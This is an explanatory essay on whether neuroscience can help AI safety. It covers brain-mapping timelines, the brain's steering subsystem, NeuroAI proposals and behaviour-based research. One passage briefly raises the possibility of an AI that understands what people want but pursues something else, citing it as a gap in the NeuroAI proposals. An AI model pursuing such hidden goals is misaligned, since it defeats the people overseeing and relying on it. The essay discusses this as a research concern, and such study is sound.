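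Human brains are even harder to study than animal brains. Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees, in which case maps of animal brains could mislead. If the steering subsystem takes up 4% of the human brain's volume, it fills about 52,000 cubic millimetres, as much as 100 whole mouse brains. Living people can be scanned, and Mass General Brigham's *State-of-the-Art 7 Tesla MRI Maps Human Brain* describes a powerful scanner that shows small brainstem regions earlier imaging often missed. However, it can't show the individual neurons in those regions.

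### Will the findings arrive in time?

Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons recorded at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. They cite estimates that the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over five years, those rates would roughly double the number of neurons recorded with electrodes, multiply the number imaged by about nine, and multiply AI computing power by between 64 and 1,000. Waiting for nearly complete recordings is therefore a poor plan, although these rates measure different quantities and don't indicate when neuroscience will produce a useful finding.

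Forecasts for mapping have also slipped. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy to hope" for a whole primate connectome in the 2020s, though he stressed that this was a weak claim. A software engineer from a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that even a mouse connectome in about a decade was somewhat optimistic, and that human-level AI would probably arrive well before anyone could emulate a brain. Byrnes answered that barcodes might remove the bottleneck. With three years left in the 2020s, nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain or shown at scale that barcodes do this.

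Byrnes also expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, leaving time for a more brain-like kind of AI. That now looks much less likely, since an Anthropic mathematician has used a language model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If today's methods lead to AI that can do most research, studying the steering subsystem will matter for safety only if the lessons apply to language models.

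The timing objection is therefore strong against whole-brain emulation and other plans that need a human connectome, but weaker against studies of single circuits, which take years instead of decades. Faster AI progress could also speed up neuroscience, since AI may take over work such as proofreading connectomes. But the same AI would presumably speed up AI research too, so neuroscience would not necessarily progress faster relative to AI.

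### Human flaws and different machines

People start wars, favour their own group and deceive one another, so a faithful copy of a human brain would not be reliably safe. Mineault and colleagues agree and propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. Byrnes likewise wants to edit human drives before using them.

Choosing which parts of the brain to copy requires more knowledge than copying all of it, because an engineer who wants compassion without spite has to know which circuits produce each and whether removing one damages the other. Upbringing matters too, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. An AI with human-like drives but nothing like a human childhood might develop values that no person has. It is fair to reply that such an AI only needs to be safer than the alternatives, but nobody knows how to measure whether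 it is.

It is also unclear how much would carry over to language models. These models first learn to predict text, and nothing in that stage resembles a hypothalamus. Marblestone and Payne note that developers then train them with rewards, often based on people's ratings of their answers, and argue that this shapes models' behavior without necessarily changing their goals. They hope that brain maps will suggest better rewards. A developer could test the general idea now by giving a model several separate rewards that level off, without knowing how any mammal's circuits do it. If that works, studying the brain will have provided a useful hint. A map might help explain a failure, but it might equally show that the brain's solution depends on having a body and a childhood.

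### Could brain research make AI more dangerous?

Anyone who finds out how the cortex learns could use that knowledge to build more capable AI, whether or not they know how to make it safe. For this reason, Byrnes hopes researchers work out the cortex later rather than sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues more broadly against emulation research, but says connectomics might be an exception because its aim isn't to work out the brain's learning algorithm.

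The exception is open to question. Whole-brain maps include the cortex, and Marblestone and Payne would publish theirs openly. A single wiring map may reveal little about learning, as Byrnes thinks, but comparing maps of animals at different ages or with different training could reveal more.

Many neuroscientists see greater capability as the main reason for AI to draw on the brain. Anthony Zador, Terrence Sejnowski and their co-authors wrote *NeuroAI and Beyond* after a US National Science Foundation workshop of about 70 people in August 2025. They argue that AI has three weaknesses that larger models are unlikely to fix: it can't act well in the physical world, it doesn't keep learning after training, and it uses too much energy and data. They propose to fix all three with principles from neuroscience. They expect a coarse digital twin of the brain to be feasible within five years for a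 mouse, ten for a primate and 20 for a human.

Zador and colleagues argue that brains are observed well enough to guide AI. They write that neuroscientists can now extract specific algorithms from neural circuits, and cite the fly connectome and Neuropixels recordings of tens of thousands of neurons at once. That number is too high, since the largest electrode recordings reach several thousand. Their better examples, such as the reflex that steadies a person's gaze when the head moves, don't need such large recordings. This reflex acts in about 10 milliseconds, and the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days when someone gets new glasses. Zador and colleagues want robots built in a similar way, with simple, fast controllers that have mathematically guaranteed limits beneath slower controllers that learn.

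This would make robots safer around people, as would Zador and colleagues' proposal for AI that tracks its own uncertainty. It does not address an AI that understands what people want but pursues something else. Zador and colleagues say that current AI has no genuine values and suggest giving it something like emotions to learn from, but they expect robots that can recognise the ethical side of their actions to be 10 to 20 years away. Their separate discussion of ethics and safety is one paragraph long.

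### Work that doesn't depend on closing the gap

Several useful kinds of research don't require better ways to observe the brain. The clearest examples use data on people's behaviour, collected without brain scans. In one project, researchers asked people which of several pictures were most alike and used the answers to fine-tune image models. The models then organised categories more as people do and coped better with unfamiliar images. In another project, people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. Models trained to attend to those parts relied less on fine detail and resisted some adversarial attacks better.

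Theories can also be useful before anyone confirms them in a brain. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Zador proposes training AI in stages modelled on evolution, starting with movement and ending with social life and language. Researchers can test this idea entirely in simulation. The motivation is that intermediate stages can make a search much smaller. A search through 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million possible outcomes, but four known stopping points along the way would split it into five searches of 16 outcomes each, or 80 in all. Real training isn't a blind search, so the saving would be smaller.

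Analysis methods have already moved from neuroscience to AI. Sparse coding, which describes activity as a combination of a few active patterns, is closely related to the sparse autoencoders that interpretability researchers use to find meaningful features in language models. Mineault and colleagues suspect that AI researchers have already adopted many of the useful methods, and see more unused potential in applying interpretability methods to neuroscience.
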